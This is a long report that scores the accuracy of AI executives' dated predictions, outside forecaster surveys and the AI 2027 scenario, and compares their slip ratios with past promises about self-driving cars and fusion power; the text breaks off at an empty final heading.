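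This report leaves Huang's statements out of its totals because Nvidia's main business is selling chips to the companies that train the leading models, and because he was describing the present, not making a forecast. His statements still matter because executives who did make forecasts can also declare that AGI has arrived. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced the start of the "AGI era" when Astra came out, although the model trailed Claude in some areas. Altman had said in 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends on 20 January 2029. If Brockman's announcement counts, Altman's forecast came true more than two years early. This report counts the forecast as still open because AGI, as usually defined, has not yet been developed.

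People's definitions of AGI differ enough to produce every possible answer. Most of these examples come from Taylor, who concluded that the term was becoming less useful.

| What counts as AGI | Who proposed it | Met by 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems with a proof checker as well as he can | Victor Taelin, a programmer | Almost certainly |
| Human-level ability at many tasks | Huang, in August 2026 | Yes |
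| Running a billion-dollar company | Huang, in March 2026 | Not shown |
| Inventing deep new conjectures and theories | Hassabis | Not shown |
| Doing all jobs | David Patterson, a forecaster | No |

Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would build AGI by the end of 2025. It missed that date, but his definition of AGI suited a bet because an outsider could test it. Other companies' models met that definition in 2026. Patterson said there was "zero chance" that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2026, but by his definition it is still far off.

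Some forecasters avoid the problem by predicting what people will say. Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, wrote in 2025 that one or more AI companies would probably claim to have created AGI in 2026 or 2027. Readers can check that prediction against press releases, and Brockman's phrase "AGI era" comes close to fulfilling it. Even if the prediction is correct, it won't show whether the company's claim is true.

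While Musk's deadline stayed about two years away, others have kept their dates fixed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, has forecast a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028 since about 2011. In 2025 he pointed out that this date was now three years away.

Hassabis, the other DeepMind co-founder on this list, set the most demanding test that an executive has attached to a date. In 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and his test was whether a system could propose something like the Riemann hypothesis, or arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 doesn't meet that test, because Bernhard Riemann had already proposed the hypothesis in 1859.

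## The combined score, and how outside forecasters did

The deadlines for the best-known claims about human-level AI are still years away, but 19 other predictions by executives are now settled. Three more came true before their deadlines, and seven had deadlines but were too vague or hedged to grade.

The table lists all 29. It omits statements with no deadline, such as OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2. It also omits Google's missed June 2026 target for Gemini 3.5 Pro, because that target lacks a dated quotation from an executive.

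| Speaker | Date | Claim | Latest deadline | Kind | Verdict | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Mar 2021 | Programs read legal documents and give medical advice | Mar 2026 | Forecast | Hit | 0.4 |
| Altman | Jun 2023 | Hallucinations stop being a topic | Jun 2025 | Forecast | Miss | Over 1.1 |
| Suleyman | 2023 | Hallucinations largely eliminated | Dec 2025 | Forecast | Miss | Over 1 |
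| Suleyman | Jul 2023 | AI turns $100,000 into $1 million | Jul 2025 | Hedge | Ungradable | – |
| Amodei | Jul 2023 | Risk that AI fills the gaps in planning a biological attack | Jul 2026 | Hedge | Ungradable | – |
| Amodei | Aug 2023 | A model resembles a well-educated person for an hour | Aug 2026 | Forecast | Hit | At most 0.85 |
| Suleyman | Sep 2023 | Inflection trains models 100 times larger | Mar 2025 | Goal | Miss | At least 2.1 |
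| Suleyman | Sep 2023 | Models 1,000 times larger across the industry | Sep 2026 | Forecast | Ungradable | – |
| Musk | Mar 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | Dec 2025 | Forecast | Miss | At least 1.5 |
| Musk | Jul 2024 | Grok 3 | Dec 2024 | Launch | Miss | 1.3 |
| Amodei | Nov 2024 | 90% on SWE-bench Verified | Nov 2025 | Forecast | Miss | 1.4 |
| Altman | Jan 2025 | Agents join the workforce | Dec 2025 | Hedge | Ungradable | – |
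| Weil, OpenAI | Early 2025 | ChatGPT does tasks in the real world | Dec 2025 | Launch | Hit | About 0.5 |
| Zuckerberg | Jan 2025 | AI equals a mid-level engineer | Dec 2025 | Forecast | Partial | 1.5 |
| Altman | Feb 2025 | OpenAI has the top competitive programmer | Dec 2025 | Hedge | Ungradable | – |
| Amodei | Mar 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Sep 2025 | Forecast | Miss | 2.3–3 |
| Amodei | Mar 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | Mar 2026 | Hedge | Ungradable | – |
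| Zuckerberg | Apr 2025 | AI writes most code for Llama projects | Oct 2026 | Forecast | Ungradable | – |
| Altman | Jun 2025 | Open-weight model | Sep 2025 | Launch | Hit | 0.5 |
| Altman | Jun 2025 | GPT-5 | Sep 2025 | Launch | Hit | 0.5 |
| Altman | Jun 2025 | AI finds novel insights | Dec 2026 | Forecast | Early hit | 0.85 |
| Musk | Jul 2025 | xAI's coding model | Aug 2025 | Launch | Hit | 0.9 |
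| Musk | Aug 2025 | Grok 5 | Dec 2025 | Launch | Miss | At least 3.3 |
| Altman | Oct 2025 | AI research intern | Sep 2026 | Goal | Hit | 0.93 |
| OpenAI | Nov 2025 | Very small discoveries | Dec 2026 | Forecast | Early hit | At most 0.8 |
| OpenAI | Nov 2025 | More significant discoveries | Dec 2028 | Forecast | Early hit | 0.3 |
| Musk | Nov 2025 | Grok 5 | Mar 2026 | Launch | Miss | At least 2.8 |
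| Musk | Jun 2026 | A new model every month | Dec 2026 | Goal | Miss | – |
| Musk | Aug 2026 | Grok 4.6 | Aug 2026 | Launch | Hit | 0.7 |

Musk's monthly goal is a miss on the assumption that he meant xAI's numbered models.

### The totals

Of the 19 settled claims, 8 were hits, 1 was a partial and 10 were misses. The hit rate is 42 percent, or 45 percent if the partial counts as half a hit.

| Speaker | Hits | Partials | Misses | Early hits | Ungradable |
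|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and others at OpenAI | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Musk | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Amodei | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Suleyman | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Zuckerberg | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI's lead is less impressive than it looks. Three of its five hits are products it launched itself, and a fourth is the research intern, which it defined and graded itself. The fifth is Altman's loosely worded claim about legal documents and medical advice. The early hits are better evidence of foresight about the direction of research, although OpenAI predicted far too late a date for the largest one. Musk has the most misses, but he is the only speaker in the table whose claims could all be graded, because he tends to name a product and a date.

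Whether a claim came true depended at least as much on the kind of claim as on who made it. Executives kept five of eight launch promises and met one of three company goals, but only two of their eight resolved forecasts came true.

| Claims counted | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits alone | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settled claims | 8 | 1 | 10 | 42% | 45% |
| All settled claims, without Musk | 6 | 1 | 5 | 50% | 54% |
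| Forecasts only | 2 | 1 | 5 | 25% | 31% |
| Forecasts, without Musk | 2 | 1 | 4 | 29% | 36% |
| Forecasts, plus early hits | 5 | 1 | 5 | 45% | 50% |
| Forecasts, with company-only readings allowed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 25% | 38% |
| Forecasts, without Amodei's "could" | 1 | 1 | 5 | 14% | 21% |
| Forecasts, plus hedges graded as forecasts | 2 | 2 | 8 | 17% | 25% |

Reading each forecast as covering only the executive's own company changes just one verdict. Amodei's forecast about code rises from a miss to a partial if it covered only Anthropic and included scripts that people run once. Removing his August 2023 claim, which a strict grader would call a hedge because he said "could", leaves the executives with one hit instead of two. The last row adds the four hedges with a reasonably clear outcome. Altman's forecast about agents was a partial, and the other three were misses. So hedging made the executives'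 record look better by keeping likely failures out of it.

Eight forecasts are too few to establish anyone's accuracy. A forecaster who was right half the time would get two or fewer hits out of eight about one time in seven. The totals will also change on 31 December, when Altman's forecast of novel insights and OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries become ordinary hits, while Musk's forecast of superintelligence and Suleyman's forecast of tireless agents will probably become misses. The score for forecasts would then be 4 hits, 1 partial and 7 misses.

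The median slip ratio is between 1.1 and 1.4 for the 18 settled claims that have one. The median is a range because the two predictions about hallucinations are in the middle of the list, and nobody knows how late they will be. Without Musk, the median is between 1.0 and 1.2, so half of the other executives' claims came true on time or only slightly late. Much of that punctuality comes from launch promises. For forecasts alone, the median is at least 1.25, or at least 1.1 without Musk.

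### A Brier score for the forecasts

None of the eight settled forecasts came with a probability, so any Brier score has to assume one. Suppose the speakers were 80 percent sure each time. The two hits score 0.04 each, and the other six, counting Zuckerberg's partial as a failure, score 0.64 each. The average is

(2 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) ÷ 8 = 0.49.

The average score is 0.35 if each prediction is assigned a probability of 65 percent, and 0.61 at 90 percent. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. The executives presumably thought their predictions were more likely than not to come true, but with only two hits in eight, any assumed probability above 50 percent gives a worse score than that. Adding the three early hits improves the scores to 0.29 at 65 percent and 0.37 at 80 percent, both still worse than 0.25.

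A coin flip may be the wrong comparison, however. The State of AI Report argues that its own predictions should be held to a lower standard because most of them concern unusual events, and anyone can score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. The same applies here. A sceptic who knew nothing about AI except that bold claims often fail, and who gave each of the eight forecasts a 20 percent chance, would have scored 0.19.

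### Why other scorecards give lower scores

Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025, including one of her own. One was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false or mostly false. The correct one came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no single system would complete more than four of a set of hard tasks. Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and prefers specific, near-term claims. Only two of the 12 predictions came from frontier AI executives, Musk and Amodei, and both predictions failed.

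The AI Forecast Ledger, which logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions, records one hit in five. Three of the five predictions came from executives, and all three were misses. One of those is Altman's sentence about agents, which the Ledger grades ignoring the word "may". Another of the five is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The number of American radiologists instead rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

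AI Forecast Ledger's list also shrank from 12 claims on 15 August 2026 to 11 on 4 September, after an unsettled claim about agents earning revenue disappeared. This didn't affect the Ledger's score, but editors who can drop claims before they are settled have some control over the eventual hit rate.

Keenable lists only missed deadlines, so its hit rate is zero by design. It includes a claim only if someone later published an assessment of how it failed, which makes famous people's claims more likely to appear. The list includes David Levy, a chess player who bet that no computer would beat him by 1978. He won that bet but is listed for later extensions that he lost. The list also counts company goals and a statement in which Altman said "might", though it marks such cases as less certain. A shorter Keenable list has six misses, three of them Musk's.

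The State of AI Report chooses its claims very differently, publishing about ten predictions a year and later grading every one. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. That is a score of 48 percent for hits alone, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. It did best on what companies would do, at 75 percent with half credit for the predictions made from 2018 to 2024, and worst on investment and geopolitics, at 38 percent each.

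Suppose executives make 100 predictions and half come true. If a compiler hears about 45 of the 50 failures but only 5 of the successes, the list will show a hit rate of 10 percent instead of the true 50 percent, even if the compiler grades every entry fairly. The table of 29 claims has some of the same selection bias, because it also relies heavily on statements that journalists and bloggers thought worth repeating. Its hit rate is higher than the Ledger's mainly because it includes routine launch promises and official company posts, which lists of high-profile predictions seldom include.

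### What 421 outsiders expected of 2025

A survey avoids the selection problem, because the organiser writes the questions before anyone knows the answers. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes one that the explainer site AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It attracted 421 people, mostly through X and a newsletter. They were hardly a neutral group, since half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

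Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: ordinary computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
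| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure contained the answer. The ranges contained it 81 percent of the time, so as a group these respondents were almost perfectly calibrated.

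The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent too low before the announcement and about 10 percent too high after it, so the errors largely cancelled when the organisers pooled the answers. The OSWorld result is hard to compare with the forecast because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

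The respondents' forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Some of them expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would suggest their models could be used for cyberattacks. But Anthropic published a high score for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 problems it attempted.

Revenue was a much bigger surprise. A few respondents may have confused annualised revenue, which is December's revenue multiplied by 12, with the year's total. The starting figure was also out of date, since it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Only 58 percent of respondents' 80 percent confidence ranges contained the result.

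The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Unlike the executives' score, this one uses probabilities that people stated themselves, but it covers only three questions about one company's decisions.

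Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same error as the group on revenue but did not follow its pattern on benchmarks. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported forecasting revenue of only about $17 billion and overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### How AI 2027 is doing

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes, a few months at a time, how AI might automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, so the group isn't made up entirely of outsiders.

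AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numbers with reality. For each measure, it estimates the pace of progress relative to the scenario. If AI took ten months to get as far as the scenario had it getting in six and a half, the pace would be 65 percent. It averages the results within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then combines the categories. The combined pace is 58 to 66 percent, which it summarises as roughly 65.

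The averaging method makes a large difference. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and most of those were on schedule. If each prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75 percent and the median 84. The combined score averages by category to keep computing power from dominating, which is reasonable, since the scenario is mainly about what AI can do. But both methods are defensible, so critics and admirers of the scenario can each cite the figure that suits them.

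Individual measures varied widely. The scenario predicted a top score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The measure furthest behind was how much AI speeds up AI research, which progressed at 17 percent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that the scenario's starting estimate of this speed-up was too high. The speed-up had since grown about as quickly as predicted, but from a lower level.

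Dividing 1 by a pace gives a slip ratio. At a pace of 65 percent, events take about 1.5 times as long as the scenario allowed. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the scenario's mid-2025 predictions about a month behind. A commenter pointed out that these predictions had been made just four months before they were due, so a month's delay is a slip ratio of about 1.25.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead regraded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, or a slip ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. The update notes that they had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had been notably too fast, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that AI had caught up.

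In November they changed their minds far more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress to calculate that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. That put the speed-up measure five months ahead of the scenario. It is closely related to the measure that had scored 17 percent in February. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4 percent.

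That estimate depends on METR's analysis of a single company, so it doesn't show that the whole scenario is ahead of schedule, but it does show that the authors could be badly wrong in both directions within a year. Their timelines lengthened during 2025, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August it moved to November 2027. Every change Musk made between 2024 and 2026 to his deadline for AI smarter than any human pushed it later.

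### Whether insiders did better

Insiders and outsiders rarely answered the same question. The closest match is SWE-bench Verified, where Amodei's forecast of 90 percent was slightly further off than the survey's median. But he made it when the best score was about 50 percent, while many of the respondents already knew about o3's 71.7 percent, so the comparison is close to a draw.

Outsiders had mixed results predicting AI's share of code. Greenblatt's dates were much closer than Amodei's, but IBM's Krishna guessed a share that was far too low for Anthropic.

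Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. OpenAI expected significant discoveries in 2028 or later. In early 2026 Cotra listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year, including writing a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic released in October and November were well beyond that standard. Cotra had expected to be wrong about one of the five, give or take, so this miss isn't a sign of poor calibration, but outsiders evidently foresaw the breakthrough no better than OpenAI did.

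Insiders may have predicted biological risk better than outsiders did. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards at about the time Amodei had warned of, while the median survey respondent thought OpenAI would probably not raise its risk rating for biological weapons in 2025. However, the companies, including Amodei's own, set the thresholds for these changes themselves.

Executives were right more often than not only about launch dates, which they control. The rest of their record gives little sign that inside knowledge helps. Their forecasts have a median slip ratio of at least 1.25, while *AI 2027* had a ratio of about 1.5 in early 2026 and 1.1 to 1.4 by August. These figures are too rough to show whether either did better. The survey's respondents look better calibrated than both, but some of the difference probably comes from the format, since they gave numerical answers to a prepared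 list of questions while most executives were talking to an interviewer or an audience.

### Whether AI became useful more slowly than it became capable

In a remark Epoch AI quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". That pattern would explain many of these errors.

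The benchmark results support the first half. A group that mostly expected human-level AI within about 15 years forecast the scores well, and when it was clearly wrong, it was usually too cautious. But the survey is weak evidence on whether optimists forecast better than sceptics. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, and the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. People who expect the same scores next year can still disagree about what those scores mean for the economy.

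Revenue is evidence against the second half, that AI has become useful only as fast as sceptics expected, because customers spent nearly twice as much on it as a group of enthusiasts forecast. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

Revenue forecasts haven't always been too low, though. *How did Leo do?* (2026) graded a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. With a few months to go, the best figure was $60 billion. A commenter thought an error of less than a factor of two was not so bad.

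Revenue also measures what customers pay, which can rise long before their own output does. Companies may be buying AI to experiment with it, or because competitors are. Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect on productivity, which fits Patel's view. Second Thoughts argued in the same discussion that revenue could be both extraordinary for such a young technology and low for models as capable as the benchmark scores implied. OpenAI and Anthropic were by then earning about $60 billion a year between them.

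Patel's distinction therefore fits companies' output better than their spending. It also fits Amodei's and Altman's errors about work better than OpenAI's errors about mathematics, where AI produced valuable results sooner than the company expected. Patel has since become more optimistic. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

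## Comparison with self-driving cars and fusion

Self-driving cars and fusion power are the usual examples of technologies whose developers promise them too early. Company leaders in both fields gave target dates as definite as those of AI executives, and most of the car and fusion dates have passed. The same grading rules apply to these predictions, including the cut-off of 5 December 2026.

### Self-driving cars

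Musk made three of the six claims below as head of Tesla. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft and its president at the time, made two in a 2016 essay. The sixth is a plan by Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Latest deadline | State in late 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer | Sep 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | Sep 2021 | A few percent at most | At least 2.0 |
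| Zimmer | Sep 2016 | Private car ownership all but ends in big American cities | Dec 2025 | Nowhere near | At least 1.1 |
| Musk | Oct 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | Dec 2017 | Tesla hasn't shown it | At least 8.4 |
| Waymo | Mar 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | Dec 2022 | About 70,000 paid trips a day | At least 1.8 |
| Musk | Apr 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | Dec 2020 | About 2,000 registered in Texas | At least 4.5 |
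| Musk | Jan 2025 | Paid rides in Austin without supervision | Jun 2025 | Began in January 2026 | 2.4 |

Musk called the coast-to-coast drive a goal and said he felt "pretty good" about it. The car would drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square, drop off its passengers and park itself, without anyone touching anything on the way, including the charger. He allowed a little over 14 months, and more than 121 have passed, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 121.5 ÷ 14.4 = 8.4. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported crossing the country without having to take over from the software, but he supervised it from the driver's seat, so his trip fell well short of what Musk described.

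Musk made the robotaxi claim at an investor event in April 2019, saying "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". The end of 2020 was 20.3 months away, and 91.4 months had passed by 4 December 2026, so the ratio is at least 4.5. By that date Tesla had registered 1,958 driverless vehicles in Texas, about 0.2% of a million. Texas has five of the eight metropolitan areas where Tesla's taxis run without a supervisor.

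Musk's figure of a million robotaxis included customers' own cars, which he expected new software to turn into taxis. Owners still can't add their cars to Tesla's taxi service. In July 2025 Musk said they would be able to "confidently next year", but in October 2026 Tesla was saying 2027.

At the 2019 event, he also made the weaker claim that there would be some Tesla robotaxis in 2020. The first rides with no safety monitor in the car came in January 2026, five years late, so he was wrong about the timing as well as the size of the fleet. They took 81 months instead of the predicted 20.3, a ratio of 4.0.

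Zimmer's claim about Lyft can easily be graded without knowing how many of its rides are autonomous. Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in October 2026, while Lyft's customers took about 16 million a week in 2024. Even if every Waymo ride had gone through Lyft, they would have made up only about 3 percent of Lyft's rides. Keenable counts Zimmer's claim about car ownership separately because it had its own wording and deadline. The ownership claim's low ratio is misleading because the deadline passed less than a year ago and the event may never happen.

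Waymo's plan is harder to grade because "up to 20,000" sets a maximum. A strict grader would call it ungradable, but the ratio in the table treats it as a company goal. Waymo now provides about 7 percent of the million daily trips it had in mind, though it operates commercially in 15 major American cities. Waymo and Zimmer were right that driverless taxis were coming but wrong about how quickly a working service would grow large.

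### Musk's yearly forecast

The six claims leave out most of Musk's dates for full self-driving, which he predicted in some form nearly every year. He introduced many of these dates with phrases such as "I think" and "highly confident", so they are forecasts.

| Date | What Tesla's cars would do | Latest deadline | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Drive with "complete autonomy" | December 2017 | 24 months |
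| November 2018 | Drive themselves "as a generalized solution" | December 2019 | 14 months |
| February 2019 | Collect you from a car park and take you anywhere without help | December 2019 | 10 months |
| July 2020 | Have the basic functions of a car that needs no driver anywhere | December 2020 | 6 months |
| January 2021 | Drive more reliably than a person | December 2021 | 11 months |
| April 2022 | Match or exceed human driving | December 2022 | 8 months |
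| July 2023 | Drive themselves fully, "maybe what you would call four or five" | December 2023 | 5 months |
| October 2024 | Drive without supervision in Texas and California | December 2025 | 14 months |

"Four or five" refers to the top two levels of the car industry's automation scale. Tesla still sells its software to private owners as a level-two system, which requires a driver to watch the road.

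In the 2019 entry, Musk said he was certain of his prediction and that "that is not a question mark", but he was wrong. If we assume he gave it a probability of 95 percent, the penalty for that one failure is about 4.3 bits under the logarithmic score. Tesla's investors later sued over his timelines. A judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that such statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism.

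The last entry is much closer to the truth than the others. Tesla began unsupervised rides in Austin only about three weeks after the deadline. The prediction was still wrong, because the rides were for taxi passengers in one city and Tesla's service in California still has safety drivers. But Musk had probably not become a better forecaster by 2024. Suppose someone predicts every January that an event will happen within 12 months, and it happens at the end of the tenth year. The slip ratios fall steadily from 10 to 1, and the last prediction is right, even though the forecaster has learned nothing.

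When a speaker keeps moving a deadline, their apparent accuracy therefore depends on which version the grader counts. The table of six claims uses Musk's first date for the coast-to-coast drive. In February 2018, after that date had passed, he said the drive could happen in "three months, six months at the outside". Using that version would raise the minimum ratio from 8.4 to more than 17.

### Fusion

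Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The fuel has to be extremely hot, and a machine produces net energy only if fusion releases more energy than it takes to sustain the reaction. Engineers call the ratio of the two Q, so net energy means a Q above 1. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) reports that only the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers, has achieved this. Net electricity is harder, because the machine has to generate more electricity than it consumes.

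| Company | Date | Claim | Latest deadline | State in late 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Oct 2014 | A prototype compact reactor | Oct 2019 | Not shown | At least 2.4 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Sep 2020 | The SPARC machine comes on line | Dec 2025 | Under construction | At least 1.2 |
| Helion | Nov 2021 | The Polaris machine produces net electricity | Dec 2024 | Not achieved, and since reworded | At least 1.6 |
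| Helion | 2023 | A power plant supplies Microsoft | Dec 2028 | Open | None yet |

The aerospace company Lockheed Martin said in 2014 that it expected to have a prototype of a truck-sized fusion reactor within five years. It has not shown one yet, so the ratio of elapsed to predicted time is at least 2.4 (145.7 months ÷ 60 months).

In November 2021, Helion, a start-up backed by Altman and others, set a bolder target of demonstrating net electricity with its prototype, Polaris, in 2024. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, notes that nearly all of Helion's competitors were aiming for the 2030s at the earliest. The target allowed about 38 months and 61 have passed, so the ratio of elapsed to allowed time is at least 61 ÷ 38 = 1.6.

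Helion has since changed the goal. Its website now describes the aim of Polaris as "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more electricity than it made. Helion said "net electricity" was poorly defined and confusing, but Neuhauser notes that the term is common in the industry and has a specific meaning. Even if Helion announces success under the new wording, it will not have met the 2021 claim.

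Helion has also softened its promise to Microsoft. In the summer of 2025 it said it would begin supplying electricity in 2028 from Orion, its first commercial plant. It now says on its website only that Orion will "begin initial operations" that year, and doesn't define the phrase. Helion's public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, told a conference that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. She said the contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year. It isn't clear whether that includes delivering any electricity, so Helion might fulfill the contract and still break its 2025 promise.

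Some physicists doubt that Helion's design can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. The design also requires the fuel's nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner found that they probably couldn't. Helion replies that it can recover energy far more efficiently than past machines did, and can do so before the nuclei cool. If the critics are right, the predicted event will never happen and the slip ratio will keep rising.

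Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spinoff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has slipped less. In October 2020 it planned to start building SPARC in 2021 and bring it online in 2025, according to an item reproduced with Nuclear News' *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin* (2026). The 2025 date hadn't changed by February 2023, when EnergyTech's *MIT Spinoff focuses on Fusion Energy Future with new Campus* (2023) reported that the company hoped for net energy soon after startup.

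The date for SPARC's first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, then slipped. heise online's *US company plans to build first commercial fusion power plant* gave 2026, and OODA Loop's *Commonwealth Fusion installs first of 18 magnets in SPARC reactor* gave 2027. In the summer of 2026 the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the machine was about 80 percent complete and that he expected construction to finish in early to mid-2027, according to Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises 1 billion*. If SPARC starts at the end of June 2027, its final ratio will be 81 ÷ 63 = 1.3, a delay of 18 months.

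Shankland, who works for the company, describes first plasma as a "training wheels mode" from which the operators will gradually move to higher power. The company had earlier aimed for net energy "as early as 2027", according to ENR's *Nuclear Power*. That target now leaves at most about a year between the end of construction and net energy.

SPARC was late even though the company had already solved the problem that experts considered hardest. Reviewers of the early design worried mainly about its superconducting magnets, and a large prototype magnet worked in 2021. The remaining engineering and construction must therefore have taken longer than planned.

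In 2023, the date for the company's first power plant, ARC, was the early 2030s, and World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) gives the same date. That fits the goal of a pilot plant within 15 years in MIT News' *MIT and newly formed company launch novel approach to fusion power*, the 2018 announcement of the venture. But ARC's designers are counting on what they learn from SPARC, and SPARC's delay leaves them less time to learn it. The unchanged date could mean that ARC is on schedule, or that nobody has revised the later steps yet.

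### Four tests

The claims about self-driving and fusion are nearly all misses, partly because people remember them for failing. The AI table includes routine launches and several hits, so comparing them with all the AI claims would be unfair. The ratios and arrivals below therefore cover only AI executives' misses.

| Test | AI | Self-driving | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median slip ratio of misses | At least 1.5 | At least 2.2 | At least 1.6 |
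| Rolling deadlines | Musk | Musk | Later dates for SPARC, new wording at Helion |
| Errors that were too cautious | Yes | None of the six | None of the three due |
| Arrived within a year of the missed date | 3 of 10 | 1 of 6 | None of 3 |

As for the other fields, the ratio for AI is the time taken divided by the time allowed. Amodei allowed 12 months for a score of 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified and it took 16.9, so the ratio is 16.9 ÷ 12 = 1.4. Musk allowed 21.6 months for AI smarter than any single human and 32.8 have passed so far, so the ratio is at least 32.8 ÷ 21.6 = 1.5. By this measure, AI leaders' misses look similar to those of the fusion companies. Self-driving has a higher median ratio, but Musk's claims account for much of the difference.

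Rolling deadlines also appear in all three fields. Musk has repeatedly pushed back his predictions in both AI and self-driving. Commonwealth Fusion moved SPARC's date before the old one had passed, which is more honest than waiting to miss it. Helion's rewording is more like how some executives have declared that AGI has arrived by choosing an easier definition.

The direction of the errors is a better reason to think that AI is different from self-driving cars and fusion. OpenAI expected significant discoveries in 2028 or later, and they came in 2026. Tesla, Waymo and Helion never delivered a promised result two years early. This is only one forecast, but it is evidence that AI companies don't always promise too much.

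Missed AI predictions also fairly often came true within a year of their deadlines, while those in self-driving and fusion almost never did. Grok 3 and the SWE-bench score both came less than a year late, and Claude was probably writing 90 percent of Anthropic's merged code within a year of Amodei's date. Four more of the ten AI misses are less than a year past their deadlines, so the count could still rise. In self-driving, only the unsupervised rides in Austin came that soon.

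### Why the delays differ

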